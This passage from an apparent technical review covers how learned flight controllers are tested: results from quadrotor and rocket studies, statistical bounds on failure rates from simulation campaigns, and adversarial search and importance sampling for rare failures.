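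The same weighting applies to severity and to faults in the computer that runs the network. *TreeFI* (2026) groups a neural network's intermediate values by size, injects hardware faults into them, and measures how often each group's faults change the network's top prediction. It then weights each group's rate by how often values of that size occur in fault-free operation. For a controller, the tester would also need to fly the vehicle with the altered commands, since one wrong command may do no harm.

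### Quadrotors with a weakened rotor

*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training a policy to fly a 330-gram quadrotor through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. The first policy trained only on the healthy vehicle. The second trained with domain randomization, in which one rotor lost between 0 and 50 percent of its maximum thrust. The third, an adaptive policy, trained on losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent in each of the four rotors.

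None of the policies received a fault signal. The adaptive policy has a second network that turns samples of recent readings, commands and their results into six numbers for the policy. This network was trained to help predict how the quadrotor's position would change after each command, so the six numbers came to reflect how the vehicle was responding. Both networks stay fixed in flight, and only the six numbers change.

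Zhou, Cao and colleagues flew each policy on 100 random five-waypoint tracks at each level of thrust loss. These are the success rates for the larger losses:

| Thrust loss in one rotor | Trained on healthy vehicle | Domain randomization | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 69 percent | Above 96 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| 45 percent | 11 percent | Above 96 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
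| 60 percent | 0 | 31 percent | Above 70 percent |

The 60 percent loss was outside the training range for all three, but it did not make level flight impossible. The healthy quadrotor can produce thrust of 3.5 times its weight, or 0.875 of the weight per rotor, and a hover requires only 0.25 per rotor. A rotor that has lost 60 percent of its thrust can still support 0.35 of the weight, and the limit for hovering would be a loss of about 71 percent. Domain randomization therefore broke down while the vehicle could still hover, although with much less thrust to spare for fast turns.

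The test had no level between 45 and 60 percent, so it does not show how sharply performance fell just past the 50 percent limit of training.

These results are good evidence that the adaptive policy copes better with a severe fault, but they don't establish that it is safer overall. If a 60 percent loss occurs in one flight in 5,000, it adds 0.014 percentage points to the domain-randomized policy's total failure rate and up to 0.006 to the adaptive policy's. The adaptive policy would lose this advantage if it had one more failure than the domain-randomized policy in every 12,000 healthy flights, and 100 tracks are far too few to measure a difference that small.

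Zhou, Cao and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor with the adaptive policy, replacing one propeller with a smaller one that reduced that rotor's thrust by about 30, 45 or 70 percent at a typical hovering thrust. They put the smaller propeller on a different rotor for each level. The quadrotor completed both test tracks every time. These flights show that the policy can fly a damaged vehicle, but they did not test a sudden loss of thrust at full speed, because the smaller propeller was in place from take-off.

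In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a learned policy to a classical PID controller. The policy could contribute up to 20 percent of the PID command. Another network estimated the vehicle's dynamics from the last second of flight. For this network, they tried both a transformer, which can relate any moment in that second to any other, and a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns.

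In simulation, one motor lost 10 to 20 percent of its speed, and the quadrotor had to hover at a target. Over 100 random starts, the transformer version succeeded in 95 percent of runs, the convolutional version in 86 percent, and the PID controller alone in 53 percent. On two quadrotors not used in training, the transformer version succeeded in 91 and 96 percent of runs.

A run counted as a success if the quadrotor stayed within 0.173 metres of the target for at least one second. A quadrotor could therefore succeed and then drift away or crash. The PID controller succeeded in 53 percent of runs, but its typical position error was 1.22 metres, seven times the limit. Kim and colleagues gave the PID controller no fault handling, so the comparison shows that adaptation helps, but not that a learned policy adapts better than a classical method would.

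### A learned policy and model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to plan a short sequence of commands, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. After a fault, it can produce unsuitable commands because the model still describes a fault-free vehicle.

In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) compared MPC with a learned policy on a 5.5 kg robot that flies like a quadrotor and folds in mid-air to land on its wheels. In one simulated test, they multiplied the strength of the four thrusters by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1, then pushed the robot sideways with different forces during the descent. The learned policy recovered from considerable pushes, though from fewer than with healthy thrusters. MPC failed in almost every case.

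The policy had trained with thrust varied by up to 20 percent from nominal, always equally across all four thrusters. The fault cut total thrust by about 9 percent, which was within that range, but the imbalance between the thrusters was new. The policy therefore generalized to a kind of fault it had not trained on.

But MPC was at a disadvantage before the fault. Its model left out the motor lag and the 20-millisecond delay in the readings, while the simulation and the policy's training included both. Under MPC, the robot often hit the ground too fast after a push, even with healthy thrusters. When Mandralis and colleagues tested the real robot without a fault, both controllers landed it successfully, the learned one at 0.5 metres per second and MPC at 1.0.

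Mandralis and colleagues expect MPC would do much better if it accounted for the fault, but it would need an explicit estimate of the fault to change its model in flight. Their result is therefore evidence against MPC with an uncorrected model. A fair test of MPC in general would include a fault estimator.

### Detecting a fault and reconfiguring the controller

The established classical approach is active fault tolerance, which detects a fault and then changes the controller. Passive fault tolerance uses a single controller that is robust enough to cope with faults without being changed.

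Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built an active system and flew it on a real quadrotor. It declares a motor failed if the measured speed drops to 20 percent of the commanded speed or less. This check can't detect a propeller that has come off, because the motor still turns. The system therefore also estimates the missing thrust from the vehicle's motion, and declares a failure when the estimate exceeds 80 percent of a rotor's maximum thrust.

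After detecting a rotor failure, the system sets the failed rotor's maximum thrust to zero in the MPC model. The remaining rotors cannot control height, tilt and heading together, so the controller stops controlling heading and lets the quadrotor spin. The planner also lowers its acceleration limit.

In one flight, an operator jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while the quadrotor hovered a metre above the ground. The system detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The quadrotor dropped to 0.45 metres, then climbed back to 1 metre while spinning almost twice a second. In a later flight with a failed rotor, it navigated an unfamiliar forest with gaps less than a metre wide at 0.8 metres per second.

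In the simulated tests, the outcome also depended on when the failure began. When a propeller failed in a hover, the system detected it in 0.11 seconds and recovered in all 20 flights. On a curved path at 2 metres per second, detection took 0.18 seconds and the system recovered in 90 percent of flights. With an earlier detection method, detection on the same path took 0.25 seconds and the quadrotor recovered in 60 percent of flights. There is even less time to respond during take-off, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues added a separate check for sudden sideways acceleration, which took 0.02 seconds.

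With these thresholds, a rotor that lost 60 percent of its thrust would not count as failed, although Zhou, Wang and colleagues say their approach can also detect partial losses. Partial faults can also be handled by continually updating the model. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) tests this on a simulated aircraft whose rudder jams 1.5 seconds into the flight. Once the measured accelerations differ enough from the predicted ones, the system re-estimates the effect of each control surface and shifts control to the surfaces that still work.

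Some faults are much harder to detect than others. Mittag and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a moment after a fault as more abnormal than the same moment in a healthy flight, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector for each fault scored above 0.99 for noisy readings and 0.92 for a stuck actuator, but only 0.70 for delayed readings. A delayed reading has a normal value but arrives late. The delay may be easier to detect in a live test if it makes the vehicle oscillate.

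Detectors also raise false alarms, and these can outweigh the faults because healthy flights are so common. Hanson and colleagues express the trade-off for a crewed rocket, where the response to a detected failure is to abort. Leaving out missed failures, which they consider unlikely, the share of flights that lose the crew is

(share with a failure + share with a false alarm) × (1 − E)

where E is the share of aborts that the crew survives. With a failure in one flight in 500, a false alarm in one in 1,000 and E at 90 percent, the loss is 0.03 percent. A more sensitive trigger might get the crew away sooner and raise E to 95 percent. But if it also raised a false alarm in one flight in 100, the loss would double to 0.06 percent.

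Zhou, Wang and colleagues report no false alarms, but each of their test groups had only 20 flights, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter.

A monitor can also switch between the two kinds of controller during a flight. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example, with one fault per 500 flights, starts with the classical controller and switches to the learned one as soon as the monitor detects a fault. With perfect detection, the total failure rate would be 0.02 percent, less than a quarter of the rate for the classical controller alone. If the monitor missed one fault in ten, the rate would be 0.027 percent. These figures assume that the learned controller does as well after a late handover as when it flies from the start, so the tester has to inject the faults again with the monitor and both controllers running together.

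## How many simulation runs are enough

A controller can pass every simulation run and still fail in flight, because the runs are only a sample. The tester therefore has to work out how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. That depends on the number of runs, the number of failures and how much risk of a wrong conclusion the tester accepts.

### No failures in N runs

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and each run is an independent draw from the dispersions. It passes one run with probability 1 − p, and N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after N clean runs, the tester sets this probability equal to a small permitted risk, such as 5 percent, and solves for p:

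(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

A controller with a failure rate above 0.299 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure. If a controller does pass them all, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 0.3 percent. The 95 percent means that, over many campaigns, this method would produce a bound below the controller's true failure rate at most 5 percent of the time.

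When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives −Np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 90 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3.

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *6-DOF Atmospheric Rocket Landing Guidance using Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Carradori (2024) reports that a learned controller met every landing limit in all 1,000 simulated flights. By the rule of three, this supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A controller that crashes once in 1,500 flights would have an even chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash. The result also doesn't show that the controller meets the three-sigma requirement of 99.865 percent success, because a controller just below that level would pass all 1,000 runs 26 percent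 of the time.

The bound applies only to the dispersions in the test. Another of Carradori's policies succeeded in all 1,000 flights with the starting states it had trained on, but in only 947 when he at least doubled the spread of those states. A flight could count as a success in either test even if the policy exceeded the limit on vertical speed, which it usually did.

### When some runs fail

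If k of the N runs fail, the tester adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures:

P(k or fewer failures) = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), for j from 0 to k

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this sum equals the permitted risk. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one for clean runs. The lower bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or more failures equals the permitted risk. These are the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bounds. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, N−k) gives the upper bound at 95 percent confidence.

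In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Guidance and Control*, Rosa, Belfo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to land an 80-tonne reusable launcher by adjusting its thrust and swivelling its engines. They trained it without wind, then tested it on 1,000 flights with wind, and 970 met all the requirements. The other 30 exceeded only the horizontal speed limit, by less than 1.5 metres per second.

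The observed failure rate is 3 percent. With a 2.5 percent risk of error on each side, the exact bounds on the true rate are 2.0 and 4.3 percent. If the tester needs only an upper bound and allows the full 5 percent risk there, that bound is about 4 percent. The campaign therefore shows that the policy succeeds in at least 95 percent of such flights, but it would not verify a requirement of 97 percent, even though that is the observed success rate.

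Rosa and colleagues also flew the policy 50 times without wind, and it succeeded every time. With no failures in 50 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8 percent. This is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the 30 failures in 1,000 runs, although the wind-free flights were probably easier.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

To plan a campaign, the tester uses the same sum in the other direction. The tester sets p to the highest permitted failure rate, decides how many failures to allow, and finds the smallest N for which a controller at that rate would pass no more often than the consumer risk permits. The result is a sampling plan. Hanson and Beard list several plans for showing 99.865 percent success with 10 percent consumer risk. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a good controller, one that fails in only 0.05 percent of runs:

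| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the good controller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,705 | 43 percent |
| 1 | 2,880 | 58 percent |
| 2 | 3,941 | 68 percent |
| 10 | 11,410 | 97 percent |

All four plans protect the buyer equally well. But the smallest would reject the good controller more than half the time, even though the controller's failure rate is well under half the permitted 0.135 percent.

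A test plan always allows fewer failures than the required failure rate times the number of runs. If 5 of 2,000 runs fail, the observed rate is 0.25 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate at 90 percent confidence is 0.463 percent. If the requirement were a failure rate of at most 0.25 percent, accepting five failures in 2,000 runs would be a poor test, because a controller with a true rate of 0.28 percent would still pass about half the time.

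To control the producer risk as well, the tester has to specify a second, lower failure rate at which a controller should usually pass. In Hanson and Beard's example, the buyer will tolerate a rate of at most 0.25 percent and the producer aims for 0.125 percent. A plan of 920 runs that allows no failures would limit the buyer's risk to 10 percent, but it would reject a controller at the producer's target rate 68 percent of the time. The smallest plan that limits both risks to 10 percent has 7,579 runs and allows 13 failures.

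Extra runs are usually worthwhile when simulation takes little compute, since without them a team may redesign a controller that was already good enough. The closer the controller's failure rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to distinguish them. With a limit of 0.27 percent and a true rate of 0.20 percent, Hanson and Beard find that the producer risk, the chance of rejecting an acceptable controller, is about 75 percent with 2,000 runs, 25 percent with 20,000 and almost zero with 200,000.

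### Bounds on percentiles

The same reasoning gives bounds on a percentile. Suppose a designer wants landing legs that can survive the 98th percentile of touchdown speed, and has 100 simulated landings. Each landing has a 98 percent chance of being no faster than the true 98th percentile. The chance that all 100 are below it is

0.98^100 = 13.3 percent

The fastest of the 100 landings is therefore an upper bound on the 98th percentile with only 86.7 percent confidence. Reaching 90 percent confidence takes 114 landings, and reaching 95 percent takes 149. This method uses order statistics, which are the results sorted by size, and works for any shape of distribution.

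A spreadsheet's percentile function gives a much lower figure. For 100 results, its 98th percentile is almost the third-highest value, which is too low whenever two or fewer landings exceed the true 98th percentile. This happens in 68 percent of campaigns. The function adds no margin for sampling error, and its estimates in the tail are more often too low than too high.

For the 99.865th percentile at 90 percent confidence, the sampling plans in the table also show which result to use: the highest of 1,705, the second-highest of 2,880 or the third-highest of 3,941. For a campaign of 2,000 runs, Hanson and Beard interpolate. They take the second-highest value and add 0.749 of the gap between it and the highest. Suppose the four fastest landings in 2,000 were at 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.3 metres per second:

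Hanson and Beard: 1.9 + 0.749 × (2.3 − 1.9) = 2.20

Spreadsheet function: 1.7 + 0.30 × (1.8 − 1.7) = 1.73

With a limit of 2 metres per second, the designer would accept the lander on the spreadsheet's figure and reject it on the other.

With n runs, order statistics cannot estimate levels much rarer than one in n. To estimate a one-in-a-million level from 2,000 runs, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a distribution to the results, or only to the worst tenth of them if the results are not normally distributed. They warn that the estimate will be very uncertain. Another option is importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often and then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency.

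### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of runs before seeing any results. Suppose a tester starts with the plan for 1,705 runs and sees one failure. The tester extends the campaign to 2,880 runs, where one failure is allowed, and if a second failure occurs, extends it again to 3,941. Each plan on its own has a consumer risk of 10 percent. But a controller right at the permitted failure rate now has three chances to pass, and it passes 18 percent of the time.

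The tester can avoid this by choosing one plan and completing it, or by using a sequential test, which sets stricter limits to account for repeated checks of the data. Adding runs to get a more precise estimate is harmless if the tester chose the total number of runs beforehand.

### Retuning on the test runs

A clean record is weaker evidence if the tester changed the controller in response to the same runs. Carradori's perfect result followed such a change. The policy he started from had met every limit in 1,000 flights except the one on vertical speed. It landed at about 6 metres per second, and the limit was 2. He chose it partly because it met the other limits. He then added a formula that takes over the thrust in the last 3 metres, a height he worked out from the policy's landing speeds in simulation, which reached 9.5 metres per second.

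The formula has only two main settings and follows from simple physics, so the improvement is probably real. However, the bound of 0.3 percent holds only if it is computed from runs that were not used to choose the policy or adjust the formula.

When a team tests several policies and picks the best, that policy can have a perfect record without being any better than the others. Suppose a team trains ten controllers that each fail in 0.3 percent of runs. Each has a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, but there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten will do so. If the team reports only that one, readers will overestimate its reliability. Carradori compared more than a dozen trained policies, so this concern applies to his results.

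The usual remedy is to keep a development set and a test set of runs. The team can use the development set as often as it likes to tune the controller, choose between policies and replay failures. It then freezes the controller and flies it on the test set, which uses new random draws. If the final test leads to another change, the changed controller needs a new test set.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) justify this strictness in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by pointing out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the one it replaced. They conclude that running the repaired software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain high confidence in the repair. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a neural network, since retraining it to fix one failure can change its commands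 in many other states.

Repeated testing and repair also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By 130 failures, this ratio had risen to 70.

### One controller or a training method

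A team that trains ten controllers with different seeds and flies each one 1,000 times has 10,000 runs but only ten independent samples of the training method. All the runs of one controller share the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses.

Suppose a training method produces a bad controller one time in ten. A bad controller fails in 5 percent of runs and a good one never fails, so the method's average failure rate is 0.5 percent. If a team trains ten controllers and tests them in 10,000 runs in total, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten are good and the team sees no failures. Using the rule of three, the team would then put the failure rate below 0.03 percent, about a seventeenth of the true average.

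The uncertainty in the campaign's average failure rate has two parts, one from the differences between controllers and one from the luck of individual runs:

variance = 0.000225/10 + 0.00475/10,000 = 0.0000225 + 0.0000005

The standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is 0.48 percentage points. If the 10,000 runs were independent, it would be 0.07. The campaign therefore estimates the method's average only as precisely as about 217 independent runs would. The team needs more seeds, because flying each controller 100,000 times instead of 1,000 would shrink only the second term and hardly reduce the standard error.

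It can apply the binomial formula to the controllers themselves. If all ten pass their own tests, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence on the share of trainings that go wrong is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26 percent

Lowering the bound to 10 percent takes 29 successful trainings. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about methods for developing software. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and then sees it succeed in all of n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, so the next project still has about an 8 percent chance of failing.

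Training is often too slow to repeat many times. Carradori's main training took about five days, so 29 of them in sequence would take almost five months. He compared networks with four, two and one attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out patterns in the earlier part of the flight. If vertical speed is again left out, they succeeded in 987, 982 and 1,000 flights respectively. The 13 extra failures with four heads are too many to be luck in the test flights, so the policy with one head was very probably better than the one with four. But he trained only one policy for each setting, so the difference could come from the seed instead of the number of heads.

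Training seeds matter when the claim is about the training method rather than one controller. If one particular controller will fly, the tester can freeze it and ignore the others, however badly they did. Chowdhury and Joshi's 100,000 flights of one rocket policy put its failure rate between 3.2 and 3.5 percent, which is precise enough for almost any decision about that policy. A company that plans to retrain the controller for each new vehicle has to make a claim about the method, as does a study that recommends the method to others. The company could instead run a full test campaign on every controller it trains.

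Before testing, Carradori froze the controller's weights and removed the random exploration used in training, so that the same inputs always produced the same commands. If exploration is left on during testing but turned off in flight, the controller tested is different from the one that flies.

Runs of a single controller can also depend on each other if there is no full reset between them, as when a car drives the same route all day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this with a separate probability that a run fails after the previous run failed. In a simulator, it is easier to reset everything and draw new conditions for each run.

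### The limit of direct testing

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually state the failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant at λ, the chance of operating for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

t = 3/λ

Showing that a system has no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the limit for airliners, therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that fails once in a billion 10-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

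Butler and Finelli also examined whether repairing faults during the test could shorten it. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

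A simulator can run faster than real time. Carradori's network takes about 6 milliseconds on a laptop processor to compute each command, which covers 0.1 seconds of flight, so one processor could run it up to 17 times faster than real time. At that speed, 10,000 processors would take about two years to run the network through three billion hours of flight, not counting the time to simulate the rocket. A smaller network or faster hardware could make this practical.

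But the result would then depend on the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the test software is trustworthy, including the part that decides if a run has failed. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the simulator omits an effect that causes a failure every 1,000 hours would use up an allowance of one failure per billion hours. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong".

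Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing, but only if it is already very strong. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Even odds of lasting another billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can reach even odds of lasting a million only by having believed in roughly that figure before the test. Other writers have since cited Littlewood and Strigini's paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The two deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

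Letting several moderately reliable networks vote helps less if they tend to fail together, even if they were trained with different seeds. If three networks each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of one another, two of them would fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that casts doubt on such calculations. Different programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Networks that share training conditions and a reward are likely to have trouble with the same states too, so a tester would have to measure how often they fail together, which at such low rates takes as long as testing a single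 system.

The same calculation applies to road vehicles, with less extreme numbers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by test driving alone. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock thought the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover such distances. This helps explain why Waymo still considers its mileage too small to compare death rates.

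Showing an improvement can take many more miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated about 5 billion miles for cars that are 20 percent safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that their model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The distance needed also depends heavily on how safe the car is. Under the exact bound, one death in 435 million miles is enough to show that a fleet is no worse than the human rate, and a car five times as safe as a human driver would have about one death in that distance.

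*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes into account evidence from before the road test. Its method starts from a limited claim that engineers can defend, such as a stated confidence that the car already meets a target, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that claim. In one example, this cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million, though the reduction is only as sound as the initial claim.

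All these calculations assume that the car, its software and the roads stay the same, which is rarely true over so many miles. In December 2025, one of that study's co-authors defended the calculations in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that if a company's evidence is too thin for its claim even under such favourable assumptions, the claim is certainly too strong. In the same discussion, Phil Koopman (2025) added that a low overall failure rate is not enough for people to accept the cars if the risk is concentrated in particular situations or shifted onto particular people.

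## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

Random runs are an inefficient way to study very rare failures. A tester can instead steer the simulation towards dangerous conditions, but the right method depends on whether the goal is to find failures or to estimate their probability. One failing case may be enough to start repairing a controller. To decide whether the controller meets its requirement, the tester needs the probability of failure, which a collection of failing cases does not provide. If a search finds 50 crashes in 200 runs, the true failure rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, because the search concentrates on dangerous conditions.

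### The cost of plain sampling

Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give the typical relative error of a failure rate estimated from N random runs, where p is the true failure probability:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (N × p))

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 percent requires about N = 100 million runs. About 100 of those runs would fail, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years. Finding one failure would take a million runs on average.

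### Searching for a failing case

A search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as the signed margin. The simplest method starts from random conditions, changes them slightly, keeps the change if the margin shrinks, and repeats. Restarting from many points makes the search less likely to get stuck.

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can also change the disturbances during the flight. It observes the vehicle, chooses the next gust or sensor error, and earns a reward when the controller does badly. The tester has to limit the disturbances it can choose, or it will learn to produce unrealistically extreme ones.

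Adaptive stress testing penalizes the adversary at each step by the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, it adds a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. For normally distributed gusts, a gust of x standard deviations adds x²/2 more to the penalty than calm air. Ten gusts of one standard deviation therefore add 5 in total, while a single gust of ten standard deviations adds 50. If both would push the lander equally far off course, the ten small gusts give the adversary a better score. The search thus looks for the most probable path to failure, which is often the one most worth fixing. But there may be many other paths, so the probability of this one is not the failure rate.

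Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, used an adversary to test two controllers for a 4.9 kg aircraft in simulation. The adversary could change six aerodynamic coefficients during the flight, within limits on size and speed of change that came from flight data. One controller was a neural network that had itself trained against an adversary, and the other was a classical design for uncertain starting states. Each flew 1,000 trials with random changes to the coefficients and 1,000 with the adversary. The errors are distances from the intended path in metres:

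| Controller | Mean error, random changes | Mean error, adversary | Average maximum error, random changes | Average maximum error, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.29 | 2.77 | 6.50 | 8.02 |
| Classical | 4.98 | 5.96 | 9.90 | 12.12 |

The adversary raised the mean error by about a fifth for both controllers. In an example flight, it mostly held the coefficients at their limits, much as a corner case does, but it changed them rapidly as the aircraft came out of a turn, which a fixed corner case would not have tested.

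These figures are not worst cases for the learned controller, because Marquis and colleagues trained the evaluation adversary against a separate classical controller to make the test independent of the policies. An adversary trained against the network might find weaknesses that this one missed. The study also doesn't define how large an error counts as a failure, so it gives no failure rate.

Training against an adversary helped only when it lasted long enough. After 500 rounds, four policies trained this way had an average maximum error of 6.46 metres, compared with 8.81 metres for four policies trained with random changes. After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained policies were the worst of all, at 10.85 metres.

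### Diffusion-guided search

Searches can waste many simulations on implausible or harmless conditions. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates realistic examples by gradually removing noise. The model learns from recorded pairs of inputs and vehicle responses. A second network predicts how close each generated pair is to failure and steers the diffusion model towards pairs closer to failure. The search then picks one promising input, runs it in the real simulator, and retrains the second network on the result.

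In one test with a line of five cars, the search had to make any two neighbouring cars come too close. It succeeded in all ten attempts, using 10 to 18 simulations on average depending on the size of the first batch, while the rival method needed about 110. It also reached its target in every attempt on six tractor-trailer manoeuvres. The simulation counts exclude the 4,000 example trajectories used to train the diffusion model, although the same model can be reused for several searches on one system.

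The method did worse on an automatic transmission. It never found a violation of three of the ten requirements, while the rival found all of them in fewer than nine simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues attribute two of the three failures to the gears. Because a gear is either engaged or not, many different inputs get the same score, and the search has no gradient to follow. A learned controller scored only as "landed" or "crashed" would pose the same problem.

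None of these benchmarks tests a learned controller, and the search stops at the first failure without estimating a probability. The search is mathematically similar to importance sampling, but it starts from the diffusion model's distribution, which may not match the conditions the vehicle will meet.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from deliberately difficult runs. The tester draws the conditions from a distribution that produces more failures, called the proposal. Each failed run then gets a weight, equal to the probability density of its conditions in reality, p(x), divided by their density under the proposal, q(x):

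estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failed runs

If a lander fails whenever one disturbance, x, exceeds 4.5, and x follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the true failure probability is 3.4 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 29 million runs to estimate that probability within 10 percent.

The tester can instead draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4.5, so that half of the runs fail. The weight is

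e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4.5)²/2) = e^(−4.5x + 10.125)

A failure at x = 4.5 counts as 0.00004 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as 0.000004. With these weights, about 510 runs give a relative error of 10 percent, and 10,000 runs give 2.3 percent.

If the lander also fails when x is below −4.3, this second region adds 8.5 in a million to the failure probability, bringing the true total to 11.9 in a million. The proposal centred on 4.5 would produce such a disturbance only about once in 1.5 billion billion runs, so a campaign of 10,000 runs would still give an estimate near 3.4 in a million. The calculated error would be 2.3 percent, and nothing in the results would show that the campaign had missed most of the failures.

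In theory, the estimate is still correct on average, but that doesn't help anyone who runs only one campaign. A run that reached the second region would have a weight of over 6 trillion, which would balance all the campaigns that missed it.

A tester who knows about the second region can easily correct the estimate. If half of the runs come from a distribution centred on 4.5 and half from one centred on −4.3, about 600 runs estimate the full failure probability of 11.9 in a million to within 10 percent. Finding every important region is the hard part. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) points out that when machine learning builds the proposal distribution, the tester has to certify that it covers the failures.

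### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal step by step:

1. Draw a set of runs from the current proposal, starting with the real distribution.
2. Rank the runs by margin and keep the worst tenth.
3. Fit a new proposal to the runs kept, using importance weights to correct for how the tester drew them.
4. Repeat until the worst tenth are all failures, then fit the proposal to the failures.
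5. Draw a new set from the final proposal and calculate the weighted failure rate.

In the example with one failure region, suppose the proposal keeps a standard deviation of 1 and only its mean can move. With large samples, the mean moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 3.32, then to 4.70. Three rounds are enough to reach a region that plain sampling would hit once in 294,000 runs.

A single bell curve fits two failure regions badly because its mean falls between them, where no failures occur. Kruse and colleagues therefore use a mixture of eight distributions. One of their tests simulates an F-16 fighter in a dive, with an automatic system that levels the wings and pulls up. Drifting angle sensors can cause two kinds of failure in this test, in which the aircraft either hits the ground or stalls.

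The F-16 test has 202 random quantities, mostly small sensor errors at successive moments, and importance weights become very uneven with so many. If a proposal is wrong by just 0.2 standard deviations in each of 200 quantities that have no effect on failure, it multiplies the number of runs needed by at least

e^(200 × 0.2²) = e^8 ≈ 3,000

Kruse and colleagues limit this problem by letting each part of the mixture vary freely in only a few directions. Across five test problems, these restricted mixtures estimated failure rates more accurately than ordinary ones. But the tests used continuous scores, and a method that ranks runs by margin cannot start if all the successful runs have the same score.

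### Subset simulation

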